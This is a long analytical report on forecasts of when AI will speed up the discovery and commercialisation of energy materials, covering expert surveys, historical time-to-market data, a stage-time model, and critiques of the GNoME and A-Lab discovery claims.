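Epoch AI begins with the computing power that developers use to train the largest models, which has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. At that pace, training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much computing power as in 2025. Epoch AI checks whether money, chips, data and electricity could keep up, and finds no clear reason they could not. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores on a test over time and reads off when the curve approaches a perfect score.

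Extrapolating test scores can't predict when AI will acquire an ability if every model still scores no better than chance, because there is no trend to extend. The method also needs a test that resembles the real work. Epoch AI wrote chapters on software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, where such tests exist, but none on materials or fusion.

Epoch AI expects AI assistants to raise productivity on desk work across research in general by at least 10 to 20 percent by 2030. The figure comes from trials in which programmers used an assistant from late 2023, and this minimum is probably much too low given what AI agents did in 2026. Epoch AI's other conclusion has held up better. It expects the physical side of research to advance proportionally less than the digital side by 2030, because better models do not remove the time that experiments and approvals take.

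Epoch AI also estimates that by 2030 AI could use about 1.2 percent of the world's electricity and cause 0.03 to 0.3 percent of global emissions, depending on how clean the power is. It estimates that existing AI applications could cut emissions by more than that if everyone adopted them. For example, routing aircraft to avoid condensation trails might cut current emissions by 0.4 percent, and managing the electricity grid better might cut them by up to 1.6 percent.

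These are upper limits, and some of the assumptions behind them are generous. The grid estimate begins with a pilot in which AI raised the economic value of wind power by 20 percent by predicting output so that operators could plan ahead. Epoch AI then assumes that this leads to 20 percent more wind power. Wind should supply about 14 percent of electricity in 2030, so the increase would equal 2.8 percent of all electricity. If it replaces fossil and other non-renewable plants, which supply 54 percent of electricity and cause about 30 percent of emissions, emissions would fall by 2.8 ÷ 54 × 30, or 1.6 percent. Epoch AI calls the assumed growth in wind power aggressive. A 20 percent rise in value does not automatically lead to 20 percent more construction, because permits and grid connections may be the real limit.

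New materials and fusion appear in a separate list of more speculative applications, without an estimate. That is reasonable because there is no trend to extend. Forecasters can extrapolate battery prices or chemistry test scores, but the number of room-temperature superconductors has been zero every year.

### Company leaders

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted "a kind of new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, or between 2036 and 2041. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expects it to include new materials that solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar breakthroughs. Hassabis did not say whether a breakthrough means a laboratory sample or panels on roofs.

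Six months earlier, Hassabis had said that AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human might arrive in five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. The two statements leave about six years between human-level AI and the golden era, so even one of the field's leading optimists seems to allow for a delay before the results arrive.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The claim covers only biology and medicine, though people often repeat it as a claim about all of science, and the 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists. Amodei also wrote that the speed of the outside world limits experiments, including in materials science. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners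 in most disciplines by 2027. Together, the two forecasts imply that biology would complete those 50 to 100 years of progress between about 2032 and 2037, but they give no date for advances in energy or materials, such as a new battery.

In its November 2025 statement *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident that it would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI made such discoveries in mathematics sooner than OpenAI expected. OpenAI also named materials science as a field that AI will speed up, but didn't define a significant discovery in that field.

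All three companies sell AI and need investors, so they gain from high expectations. They have also seen models that outsiders have not, and in mathematics the events of 2026 were closer to their expectations than to LEAP's. This is a good reason to take their forecasts of AI ability seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about solar panels, because seeing an unreleased model doesn't help them estimate how long a factory takes to build.

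### Governments and agencies

The US government launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy runs the program, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by combining AI with the national laboratories' data, supercomputers and facilities. Its priorities include fusion and critical materials.

Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year. Epoch AI's upper figure of 20 percent would equal less than three years of that growth, even if it applied to all research and not only desk work. The target is therefore well above Epoch AI's minimum, though perhaps not above what current models could do for desk work. The larger difficulty is that "productivity" could mean papers, patents, discoveries or products per dollar. AI can already help a scientist write twice as many papers, so an official who counted papers might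 declare success even if the energy supply had not changed. A target also differs from a forecast, because a government may set a target it expects to miss if an ambitious number attracts money and staff.

In October 2025, the European Commission launched a strategy that aims to help scientists adopt AI. This aim is closer to LEAP's measure of use than to a prediction about results.

*Energy and AI*, an April 2025 report by the International Energy Agency, which advises its member governments on energy, estimates that if companies widely adopted existing AI applications, the emissions savings could equal about 5 percent of energy-related emissions in 2035. These savings would come from running factories, buildings and vehicles more efficiently. The agency also thinks AI is well suited to the search for battery and solar materials, but the 5 percent estimate doesn't depend on finding new ones.

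### Reasons to expect slower progress

In 2025, many of the LEAP panelists with low forecasts doubted that language models could do creative research without a new architecture. The mathematical results of 2026 have badly weakened that argument. Some also expected older researchers to resist AI. That resistance would slow AI's spread, but probably not for long if rivals were getting better results with it.

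Their argument about testing is stronger, and some evidence from medicine supports it. Murphy and colleagues gave the panel a 2024 analysis by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group, covering 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. Between 80 and 90 percent passed, compared with 40 to 65 percent for drugs in the past. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, roughly the historical rate.

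The sample is small, and companies may have started with unusually safe molecules. Still, AI seems to have helped with the property that was easier to predict but not with the one that matters most to patients. The same could happen with materials. AI might become very good at proposing crystals that chemists can make, which would raise the success rate at the second milestone, but just as many might fail later because they crack, react with moisture or cost too much.

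Materials researchers such as Kulik and Coley cite scarce data and the narrow range of experiments that robotic laboratories can run as obstacles. Companies such as Periodic Labs are spending heavily to solve these problems, but the time it takes to age a battery or build a production line is harder to shorten with money.

### The forecasts side by side

The table uses the five milestones defined earlier. "None" means the claim could come true without any material or machine reaching a milestone.

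| Who | When made | Claim | Date | Milestone | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | About 30% of papers in three fields are AI-engaged | 2030 | None | Mixed; 57 of 277 work in industry |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | 23% of panelists will call AI progress "rapid" | Dec. 2030 | None | Mixed, as above |
| Metaculus users | Around Sept. 2025 | Fusion gain of at least 5 | July 2037 | Fourth (fusion) | Points and reputation |
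| Metaculus users | Around Sept. 2025 | Fusion supplies 0.1% of primary energy | July 2051 | Fifth (fusion) | Points and reputation |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Desk research is at least 10–20% more productive | 2030 | None | Google DeepMind commissioned it |
| Demis Hassabis | Feb. 2026 | Golden era, with fusion or solar breakthroughs | 2036–2041 | Not stated | Runs Google DeepMind |
| Dario Amodei | Oct. 2024 | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | 5–10 years after powerful AI | None | Runs Anthropic |
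| OpenAI | Nov. 2025 | AI makes more significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond | Not stated | Sells AI |
| US government | Nov. 2025 | Research productivity doubles | About 2035 | None | Funds the program |
| International Energy Agency | Apr. 2025 | Existing AI could save 5% of energy emissions | 2035 | Fifth, for software already on sale | Funded by governments |

Only the Metaculus forecasts give a date for a physical milestone in fusion, and no entry in the table gives one for batteries, solar cells or superconductors.

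### Disagreements about facts and about words

The clearest factual disagreement is about how soon AI will match the best human experts. Anthropic expected this by 2027. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

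Part of that gap comes from the definition. LEAP requires a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A model that could win Nobel Prizes in physics would still fail if it fell short of that standard in event planning. That breadth hardly matters for energy research. But the definition can't explain all of a gap of more than 20 years, and the two sides also seem to expect different rates of progress.

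They also disagree about how much laboratory work a computer can replace. Hassabis thinks moving drug discovery from the laboratory to simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient. Epoch AI expects experiments to hold back the physical sciences at least until 2030. Anyone with access to project records could settle this disagreement by measuring the time from a proposed material to a working device, which should shrink if simulations become good enough for chemists to skip most tests.

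Other apparent disagreements would disappear if people used words the same way. The LEAP panelists who expected abstracts to stop mentioning AI predicted a low share of AI-engaged papers, and those who expected everyone to use AI predicted a high share, but both groups may expect scientists to be doing the same things in 2030. Epoch AI's forecast stops in 2030 and Hassabis's begins in 2036, so they don't contradict each other on dates either.

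Nearly everyone could be right. By 2036, most materials papers might use AI, the US government might count twice as many discoveries per dollar, and Hassabis might point to a remarkable solar material in a laboratory, while the panels on sale still use the same materials as today's. To find out who really disagrees, one could ask each of them how likely it is that, by the end of 2036, a company will have sold at least 1 gigawatt of solar panels containing a light-absorbing material that AI proposed first.

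## How long a discovery takes to reach use, and how much of that time AI can remove

A solar material that AI proposed this year would have about ten years to reach mass production and meet that 2036 test. Most earlier energy materials needed longer. Forecasters can take a base rate from the histories of those materials, and can look at the work that filled those years to get some idea of how much of the time AI could remove.

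### Five dated histories

| Material | First report | First sale | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 |
| Silicon solar panels on the German grid | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 |
| Neodymium magnets | 1984 | 1986 | 1990s |
| High-temperature superconducting tape | 1987 | About 2006 | Not yet |
| Perovskite solar cells | 2009 | 2022–2024 | Not yet |

The dates for lithium-ion batteries and silicon panels come from *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* by Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018). They date an invention from the first laboratory test of a prototype. They count wide use as beginning when the number in use first reaches 20 percent of its highest level to date.

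The lithium-ion battery took about 12 years to go on sale. Chemists at Oxford had a good positive electrode by about 1980, but a negative electrode of lithium metal grew needles that could short-circuit the cell. A Japanese team replaced the metal with carbon in 1985, and Sony began selling the battery in 1991. The battery took another 15 years to come into wide use in phones, laptops and other consumer products.

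How long silicon solar panels took to reach use depends heavily on what counts as use. Bell Laboratories made the first practical cell in 1954 and used a panel to power telephone lines in Georgia the next year. The first commercial units to supply the German grid came 36 years after that. In 2009, the date given for wide use, solar still supplied only about 1 percent of Germany's electricity.

Neodymium magnets, now common in electric cars and wind turbines, went into commercial production two years after the first papers. Manufacturers already bought magnets made of samarium and cobalt, and cobalt had become expensive and hard to get. The new magnets were stronger and could do the same job, so their makers did not have to wait for anyone to invent a use for them.

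In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that superconducts in liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. But the ceramic is brittle, and current passes poorly between crystal grains that point in different directions. To make superconducting tape from it, companies had to learn how to grow an aligned film on long strips of metal. They were selling useful lengths by about 2006, nearly two decades after the discovery. (Tape made from a related bismuth ceramic went on sale in the 1990s.) Most buyers still use the tape to build research magnets, demonstration cables or experimental fusion machines.

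Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. A Japanese group reported the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, with an efficiency of 3.8 percent. Efficiency then rose faster than it had for any earlier solar material, but the cells decayed quickly. The first panels reached customers between 2022 and 2024, depending on whether early shipments in China are counted.

### What a larger study found

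Gross and colleagues dated 13 technologies in the same way, from cash cards to nuclear power. The median time from invention to wide use was 32 years. The shortest was 20 years, for the flat-screen television, and the longest was 69, for the car. The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, and the nine other products took 27. Products that replaced something people already bought took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for those that needed a new market.

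The median time from first sale to wide use in the sample was 18 years. Even if AI had removed all the time before first sale, the typical technology would still have taken 18 years to reach wide use.

The sample is small, and some of the delays had little to do with engineering. Efficient gas-fired power stations took 46 years to come into wide use in Britain, partly because European rules restricted burning gas for power from 1975 to 1990. Wide use came only five years after the first commercial plants opened. The car's 69 years also reflect how the study measures wide use, because American car ownership kept growing with population and income for most of the century, which pushed the 20 percent mark later. For technologies that are still spreading, the study probably dates wide use too early, because their eventual peak is unknown.

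### The origin of "10 to 20 years"

People often say that new materials take 10 to 20 years to reach the market. The best-known source is the National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), a White House paper that launched a program to halve the time. It says the process takes "typically about 10 to 20 years from initial research to first use." Its only worked example is the lithium-ion battery, which it measures from the mid-1970s to "wide market adoption" in the late 1990s, several years after the battery's first use in 1991.

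The paper also quotes a 2008 report by the National Research Council, which gives the same range. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* (2001) says that a new material may take 15 to 20 years to go from invention to widespread adoption, compared with 2 to 5 years for a consumer product. The 20-year figure goes back at least to 1995, when the metallurgist Thomas Eagar, writing in *Technology Review*, listed nine materials with gaps of about that length. Eagar chose the examples to illustrate delay, so they are weak evidence of how common such delays are.

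Later documents repeated the range. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Materials Manufacturing* (2016) gives "10-20 years or more" and counts only to initial commercialization. Thus the same numbers have described the time to first use, to first sale and to widespread adoption. The government had promised to halve this time without ever measuring it, so NIST, the US standards institute, needed a consistent method of measurement. Its *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) acknowledged that nobody had yet used one across materials and industries.

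The follow-up study, *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (Scott, Walsh and colleagues, 2018), relied on the opinions of more than 120 industry experts, whose answers in interviews averaged 10.2 years. This period runs from a company's decision to look for a material for a particular purpose to the material's first commercial use. It excludes the years that pass after a university discovery before anyone finds a use for it, so a low figure is to be expected.

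A forecaster can still use 10 to 20 years as a rough range for the time from first report to first sale. Lithium-ion batteries, superconducting tape and perovskite cells all fall within it, but the magnet took only 2 years and the grid-connected panel took 37. Reaching wide use takes longer than this range.

### Failures and unfinished cases

Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, so all 13 technologies in their study succeeded. The study can therefore show how long success took, but not how likely it was. This survivorship bias makes new materials seem quicker to reach use and more likely to succeed than they are.

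In a hypothetical group of ten materials, one reached the market after 10 years and another after 20. Four are still unsold after 25 years. The last four are also unsold, but chemists first reported them only eight years ago. A forecaster who looked only at the two successes, which took 15 years on average, might expect the next material to take 15 years.

Counting all eight unsold materials as failures would understate the chance of reaching the market, since four of them are still young. A better estimate counts each material for the years it has been observed, so the four young ones are evidence only about the first eight years. Of the six old enough to judge over 20 years, two reached the market in that time, so the chance of doing so is about one in three.

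*Born-Qualified* (Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how research on lithium-sulfur batteries in the 2000s promised an electrode with 5 to 10 times the capacity of lithium-ion. Most tests used coin-sized cells and ran for 50 to 200 charges. Sulfur compounds moved through the cell and wore it out, faster after about 100 charges, and the other parts of a real battery reduced the advantage to about twofold. Lithium-sulfur batteries still aren't in wide use, so a list of successes would leave them out.

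The number of unfinished cases also depends on when we start measuring. *Beyond Structure* (Lambard, 2026) reports that chemists have made fewer than 2 percent of more than 50,000 low-energy materials found in large computer surveys. Nobody has tried to make most of them, so this is not a failure rate. But if we measure from when a computer proposes a material, we have to count all the unmade ones as unfinished cases.

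### The stage formula

Suppose a material goes through several stages in order. Let *d* be the number of years a stage takes without AI, and *a* its acceleration factor, or how many times faster it runs with AI. The total time is

T = d₁/a₁ + d₂/a₂ + d₃/a₃ + …

Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

Consider an invented material with an 18-year path, made up of 5 years of discovery, 6 of testing and 7 of scale-up.

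| | Discovery | Testing | Scale-up | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Discovery 10 times faster | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 13.5 |
| Discovery 100 times faster | 0.05 | 6 | 7 | 13.05 |
| Testing and scale-up also twice as fast | 0.05 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.55 |

Making discovery 100 times faster shortens the whole path by only 28 percent. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, and going from 10 to 100 times faster saves less than six months. Even if discovery were instant, the other two stages would still take 13 years. Doubling their speed would save another six and a half years.

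### Overlapping stages and better candidates

The formula assumes that each stage starts only when the one before it ends. A company could instead begin scale-up two years into testing. If discovery were 100 times faster and the other stages took as long as before, the material would be ready after 9.05 years (0.05 + 2 + 7) instead of 13.05. The overlap saves four years, but the company may have to scrap a half-built factory if the tests go badly.

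Overlap also changes which stages are worth speeding up. If testing now took three years instead of six, the total would still be 9.05 years, because scale-up would finish last either way. Only starting scale-up earlier or doing it faster would shorten the total.

Failures matter even more for a team that has to start again after each one. The full report of the study by Scott and colleagues, which NIST published, breaks the process into four stages. The experts' average answers were:

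| | Design | Development | Manufacturing trials | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (years) | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Chance of reaching the next stage | 29% | 48% | 72% | — |

Multiplying the three chances gives about 10 percent, so a company must start roughly ten projects for each success. A team running one project at a time would spend about 40 years per success, with about 25 on design, 9 on development, 3 on manufacturing trials and 2.5 on first use.

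The experts thought better data and models could cut the number of starts per success from 9.8 to 5.0. If every stage took as long as before, that would reduce the team's total time to about 24 years. Making design 100 times faster, with failure rates unchanged, would reduce it to about 14 years. Fast discovery therefore helps a team that keeps starting over much more than the simple formula implies.

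By contrast, an industry with dozens of teams runs its projects side by side, so failures waste more money than time. The experts estimated that a year of manufacturing trials costs 16.5 times as much as a year of design. A model that could rule out unworkable materials before those trials would save a lot of money, which could fund more attempts.

### Acceleration factors measured in laboratories

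Most published acceleration factors measure less than a whole stage. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected 33 of them from research on laboratories where an algorithm chooses the experiments. They define the factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. If random choices take 60 experiments and the algorithm takes 10, the factor is 6. The 33 factors had a median of 6 and ranged from 1.3 to 100.

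The factors usually came from comparisons with random sampling or a fixed grid of tests, and few chemists work that way. The factor of 100 came from a simulation based on earlier measurements of palladium films, in which the algorithm matched 10,000 random samples in 100 steps. Only 7 of the 33 factors came from new physical experiments. Their median was 18, but most of these comparisons were also with grids or random choices.

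The factor also depends on the target. In one of the seven, a robot searched for the toughest version of a small mechanical structure, and its search was compared with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The factor was 18 if the target was the best result from the grid and 56 if it was the algorithm's own best result.

Few studies compare algorithms with people, and their results are less dramatic. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10, a factor of 1.3. That problem had only one variable, which suits people. In a harder test, an algorithm and 50 chemists each tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten dimensions to explore. The chemists were ahead by 15 percent over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions,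 which none of the chemists did.

Adesiji and colleagues also found that factors tend to rise with the number of variables. The benefit over random sampling peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then declined because random choices eventually cover most of the options.

These acceleration factors compare numbers of samples, not days. Suppose a chemist needs 60 samples and can heat 20 at once, which takes three rounds. An algorithm that needs only 10 samples, but waits for each result before choosing the next, takes ten rounds. It finishes later despite having an acceleration factor of 6. Software that picks samples in batches can avoid this delay, though it usually needs a few more samples.

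*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists other ways to inflate a speedup factor, such as choosing an easier measurement or leaving out setup time and human labor. The factor of roughly 100 for Berkeley's A-Lab is a different measure, comparing how quickly a robot and a person run experiments, regardless of how well those experiments are chosen.

Medicine has the same problem. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) finds that the most impressive figures for acceleration often come from a single task or ideal conditions. It cites a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although other research suggests that a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. An AI that did the reading in a minute would save very little of those 17 weeks unless journals also changed how they handle papers.

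A forecaster needs the speedup for the whole discovery stage, measured in calendar time. If choosing and running experiments takes one of the five years of discovery, making that part six times faster shortens the stage to about 4.2 years, a speedup of only 1.2 times. The other four years might go to interpreting samples, which Lambard describes as often the slowest and most manual part of the work.

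### Faster discovery without faster products

Spurgeon and colleagues write that scientists can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, but the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. They attribute this to problems that a chemist can't see in a small sample. The machine that made the sample may have no industrial equivalent. A recipe that is affordable for a few milligrams may be too expensive by the ton, or use up much of the world's supply of an element. A material that works alone may react badly to the heat or chemicals needed to add the next layer of a device.

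Spurgeon and colleagues also blame the goals that researchers give their software. Most automated laboratories maximize one property, such as how well a material conducts ions, because it is easy to measure and compare. To support this point, they compare laboratory records for solar cells, batteries and power electronics with the performance of commercial products. Technologies with a large gap between the two tended to have a small market share. Cadmium telluride laboratory cells, for example, are well short of their theoretical limit, but commercial panels perform almost as well as the cells and have found buyers. A large market could also be partly responsible for a small gap, since it attracts money for the engineering that narrows it.

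Their remedy is to include manufacturing, cost and lifetime in the search from the start. For instance, an automated laboratory would test full batteries instead of single electrodes, and use production methods that a factory could copy. In the stage formula, this might make discovery slower, but it would shorten the total time if it prevented enough later failures.

The paper contains no new measurements of time to market, and its main claim calls for caution because many of the fast discovery tools are only a few years old. A material found in 2022 that needed ten more years of work would reach the market in 2032, so nobody could yet have seen its full path. The stage formula also implies that total time won't fall in proportion when only one stage speeds up. The claim is probably true, but it doesn't show whether the later stages are about to get faster.

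The Materials Genome Initiative is an older test of whether the time from discovery to use can be halved. Fifteen years after its launch, Spurgeon and colleagues credit it with dramatically faster discovery but say it mostly left manufacturing for later. No one can say how close it came to halving the time, because there is no measured baseline.

### A study that collapsed

If AI speeds up one stage and not the next, untested ideas should pile up between them. A longer backlog can help, because a chemist with time to test ten ideas can choose better ones from 200 than from 20, provided that some model can rank them.

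*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, seemed for a few months to have measured how much AI adds to the output of a materials laboratory. It described an experiment on 1,018 scientists at the materials laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. Teams given an AI tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents, and increased product innovation by 17 percent. Leading economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it.

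In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site and from the journal considering it. The author had already left the university. MIT did not publish the review, citing privacy rules.

The numbers aren't evidence for the stage formula or for anything else, though they are tempting to cite because they match its prediction of a large gain in discoveries and a smaller one in products. A forecast that cites them, or cites a report that relied on them, needs to be redone without them.

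### Could AI speed up the later stages too?

Testing, engineering and factory design also involve a lot of thinking. Engineers simulate equipment, write control software, compare suppliers and work out why a batch failed. AI agents can do a growing share of this work, and the formula does not require the later factors to stay at 1.

There is good evidence that AI can shorten one kind of testing, the measurement of battery lifetime. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, wanted to find which of 224 ways to charge a battery quickly would wear it out least. One model predicted each battery's lifetime from its first charges, and another chose what to test next. They had an answer in 16 days, while testing everything to the end would have taken more than 500. This was about 30 times faster than a brute-force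 search, but the lifetime model had learned from similar batteries, and a new chemistry may fail in ways that don't appear in earlier data.

Scott and colleagues give the broadest estimate. The experts they interviewed thought that better data, simulations and machine learning could cut the average path from 10.2 years to 6.6. The interviews took place before current AI existed, so the estimate may be too low, and the experts were also guessing about tools they had not used. According to NIST's full report, the main benefit of simulation is usually that companies fail fewer of the required tests, though they still have to run them.

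There is much less evidence on factories, and none of the studies here measured how much sooner a plant opened because AI helped to design it. One way to estimate the effect is to separate work from waiting. Suppose that in the 18-year example, 2 of the 6 years of testing and 3 of the 7 years of scale-up are work that AI could do ten times faster. The other 8 years of testing and scale-up are spent waiting for samples to age, equipment to arrive, concrete to set and officials to decide. If discovery were also 100 times faster, the total would be 0.05 + 4.2 + 4.3 years, or about 8.5 years. That is less than half of the original 18 years, with waiting making up nearly all of it.

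AI would also shorten some of the waiting. Companies can order equipment earlier if they trust their predictions, and lifetime models can replace part of a long test if customers and insurers accept them. Other delays depend on people who have little reason to act quickly. The International Energy Agency notes that landlords often have little incentive to pay for better insulation when their tenants pay the heating bills, and that the future of small nuclear reactors depends on whether communities welcome them.

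The neodymium magnet avoided most of these delays without AI, because it could replace a product that factories already bought. An AI system that proposed only materials existing production lines can handle might therefore save more years than one that proposed a hundred times as many without that restriction.

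## How to check a claim that AI has discovered a material

Any estimate of how long a new material will take to reach the market needs a starting date, but companies often announce a discovery when they have only a calculation. In two of the best-known cases, other chemists concluded that the supposedly new materials had been known for years, some for decades. Readers can tell what stage a claimed discovery has reached by asking five questions in order.

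| Question | Evidence to look for | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it new? | A search of the literature that includes close variants of the same crystal | Treating absence from one database as proof |
| 2. Did anyone make it? | A sample, with its recipe, and ideally a second sample from another laboratory | Counting a calculation |
| 3. Does the measurement show what is claimed? | Known materials explain the data worse than the new one does | Checking only that the new material fits |
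| 4. Does it beat the existing option? | A side-by-side test in a working device | Comparing a simulated value with a measured one |
| 5. Can a factory make it cheaply, and will it last? | Pilot production, a cost estimate and aging tests | Extrapolating from a few milligrams or a few days |

The questions run roughly from cheap to expensive. A literature search may take a day, while an aging test can take years.

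A claim can still hold if the answer to the first question is No, because a known compound can have a use that nobody has tried. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, observe that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring known compounds. In such a case the discovery is the use, so questions 3 and 4 matter most.

### GNoME: 381,000 predicted crystals

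In most announcements of AI-discovered materials, "stable" means that a crystal's calculated energy is no higher than that of any known combination of competing compounds with the same elements in the same overall proportions. The lowest energies at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull. Suppose the best known combination has an energy of -1.000 electronvolts per atom and a candidate has -1.020. The candidate is 20 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below the hull, so it should not break down into the other compounds. If somebody later finds a competitor at -1.030, the candidate is 10 meV per atom above the new hull and no longer counts as stable.

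*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, November 2023) reported that Google DeepMind's GNoME had found 2.2 million crystals below the hull drawn from earlier databases. Many of these competed with one another, so when the team redrew the hull to include them all, 381,000 new crystals remained on it.

GNoME worked in rounds, using DFT to check its neural network's picks and adding the results to the training data. For candidates with a full structure rather than just a chemical formula, the share of picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent. Because this "hit rate" compares one calculation with another, it doesn't measure how many of the crystals a chemist could make. When checked with a more accurate version of DFT, 84 percent of the crystals with two or three elements were stable.

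The company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), was bolder than the paper. It compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

The best evidence for GNoME is that other laboratories independently made 736 of the crystals it predicted. The project started from databases as they stood in March 2021, so these matches show that its method can identify real compounds. But the chemists who made these crystals had not used GNoME's predictions, so the 736 are not AI-assisted advances. They make up about 0.2 percent of the predicted crystals, which is not a success rate because nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

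Cheetham and Seshadri, two experimental chemists, examined the published list, which by then had 384,870 entries. About 11 percent contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium. Roughly 6,750 entries contained actinium, and a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of it. One candidate, TbSmF₃₀, had so much fluorine that its crystal included loose fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does.

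More commonly, many entries put very similar metals in separate, fixed positions. Terbium and samarium atoms, for example, have nearly the same size and the same charge in such compounds, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random. The result would often be a slight variation on a known compound. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each one.

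They still thought the overall chemical formulas were credible and expected the list to include some truly novel compounds, though they had not found a striking one. Their sample of ten is too small to estimate how many of the listed compounds are novel. They also objected to the word "materials," because a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, and GNoME's developers had shown a use for almost none of the compounds.

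Chemists have since used the list. In a conference talk, Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, cited a paper by Miura and colleagues about using the list to make new materials. A few such successes would answer the second question only for those compounds, not for the hundreds of thousands that nobody has tried to make.

### A-Lab: 41 reported successes

The Berkeley group published the first results from its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, on the day the GNoME paper appeared. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures, and other models analyzed the X-ray results. If the target made up less than half of the sample, the software tried another recipe.

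Much of the later dispute was about the X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose angles and heights depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a sample, chemists use Rietveld refinement, in which software calculates the pattern a proposed crystal would produce and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match doesn't prove that the sample is the proposed crystal, because different crystals can have almost identical patterns.

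Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the patterns again and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They examined 36 compounds that they counted as full successes and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

- In 24 cases, nothing in the data supported the predicted arrangement of atoms, and chemists already knew a version with the atoms mixed.
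- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measurement very poorly.
- In 8, the team had compared the measurement with a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 3, the compound was already in the literature.

In one target, Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel were supposed to occupy separate positions in the crystal. That arrangement would add a peak at about 21 degrees to the X-ray diffraction pattern, but the sample's pattern had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues identified the sample as a mixed magnesium-nickel oxide of a kind chemists had studied for many years. Five other targets closely matched lead-antimony oxides reported in the 1980s.

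The critics lacked the original data files and had to trace the patterns from published graphs, so they did not present their own fits as final. Their most important point, which does not depend on any single fit, is that anyone who claims a new compound should first show that known compounds can't explain the measurement.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that "novel" had meant new to their prediction software, "not necessarily new to science." They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They analyzed the patterns for the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 successes and judging four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis, and the paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

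The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 percent. This counts a sample as a success even if some of its atoms are mixed, though Leeman and colleagues would call such a sample a different compound. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from this definition. A forecaster interested in how well robots follow and improve recipes can use the 63 percent, with some caution about the X-ray fits. In a forecast about new materials, A-Lab's 2023 campaign should count as zero until somebody shows that one of the 36 was new.

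### MatterGen: one compound in the laboratory

Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model, so it builds each crystal out of random noise. A crystal is a small box of atoms repeated in every direction, so a computer can describe it by the shape of the box, the elements in it and their positions. During training, the developers scramble all three by increasing amounts, and a neural network learns to undo the scrambling. Further training on crystals with known properties lets the user steer the results toward a desired property.

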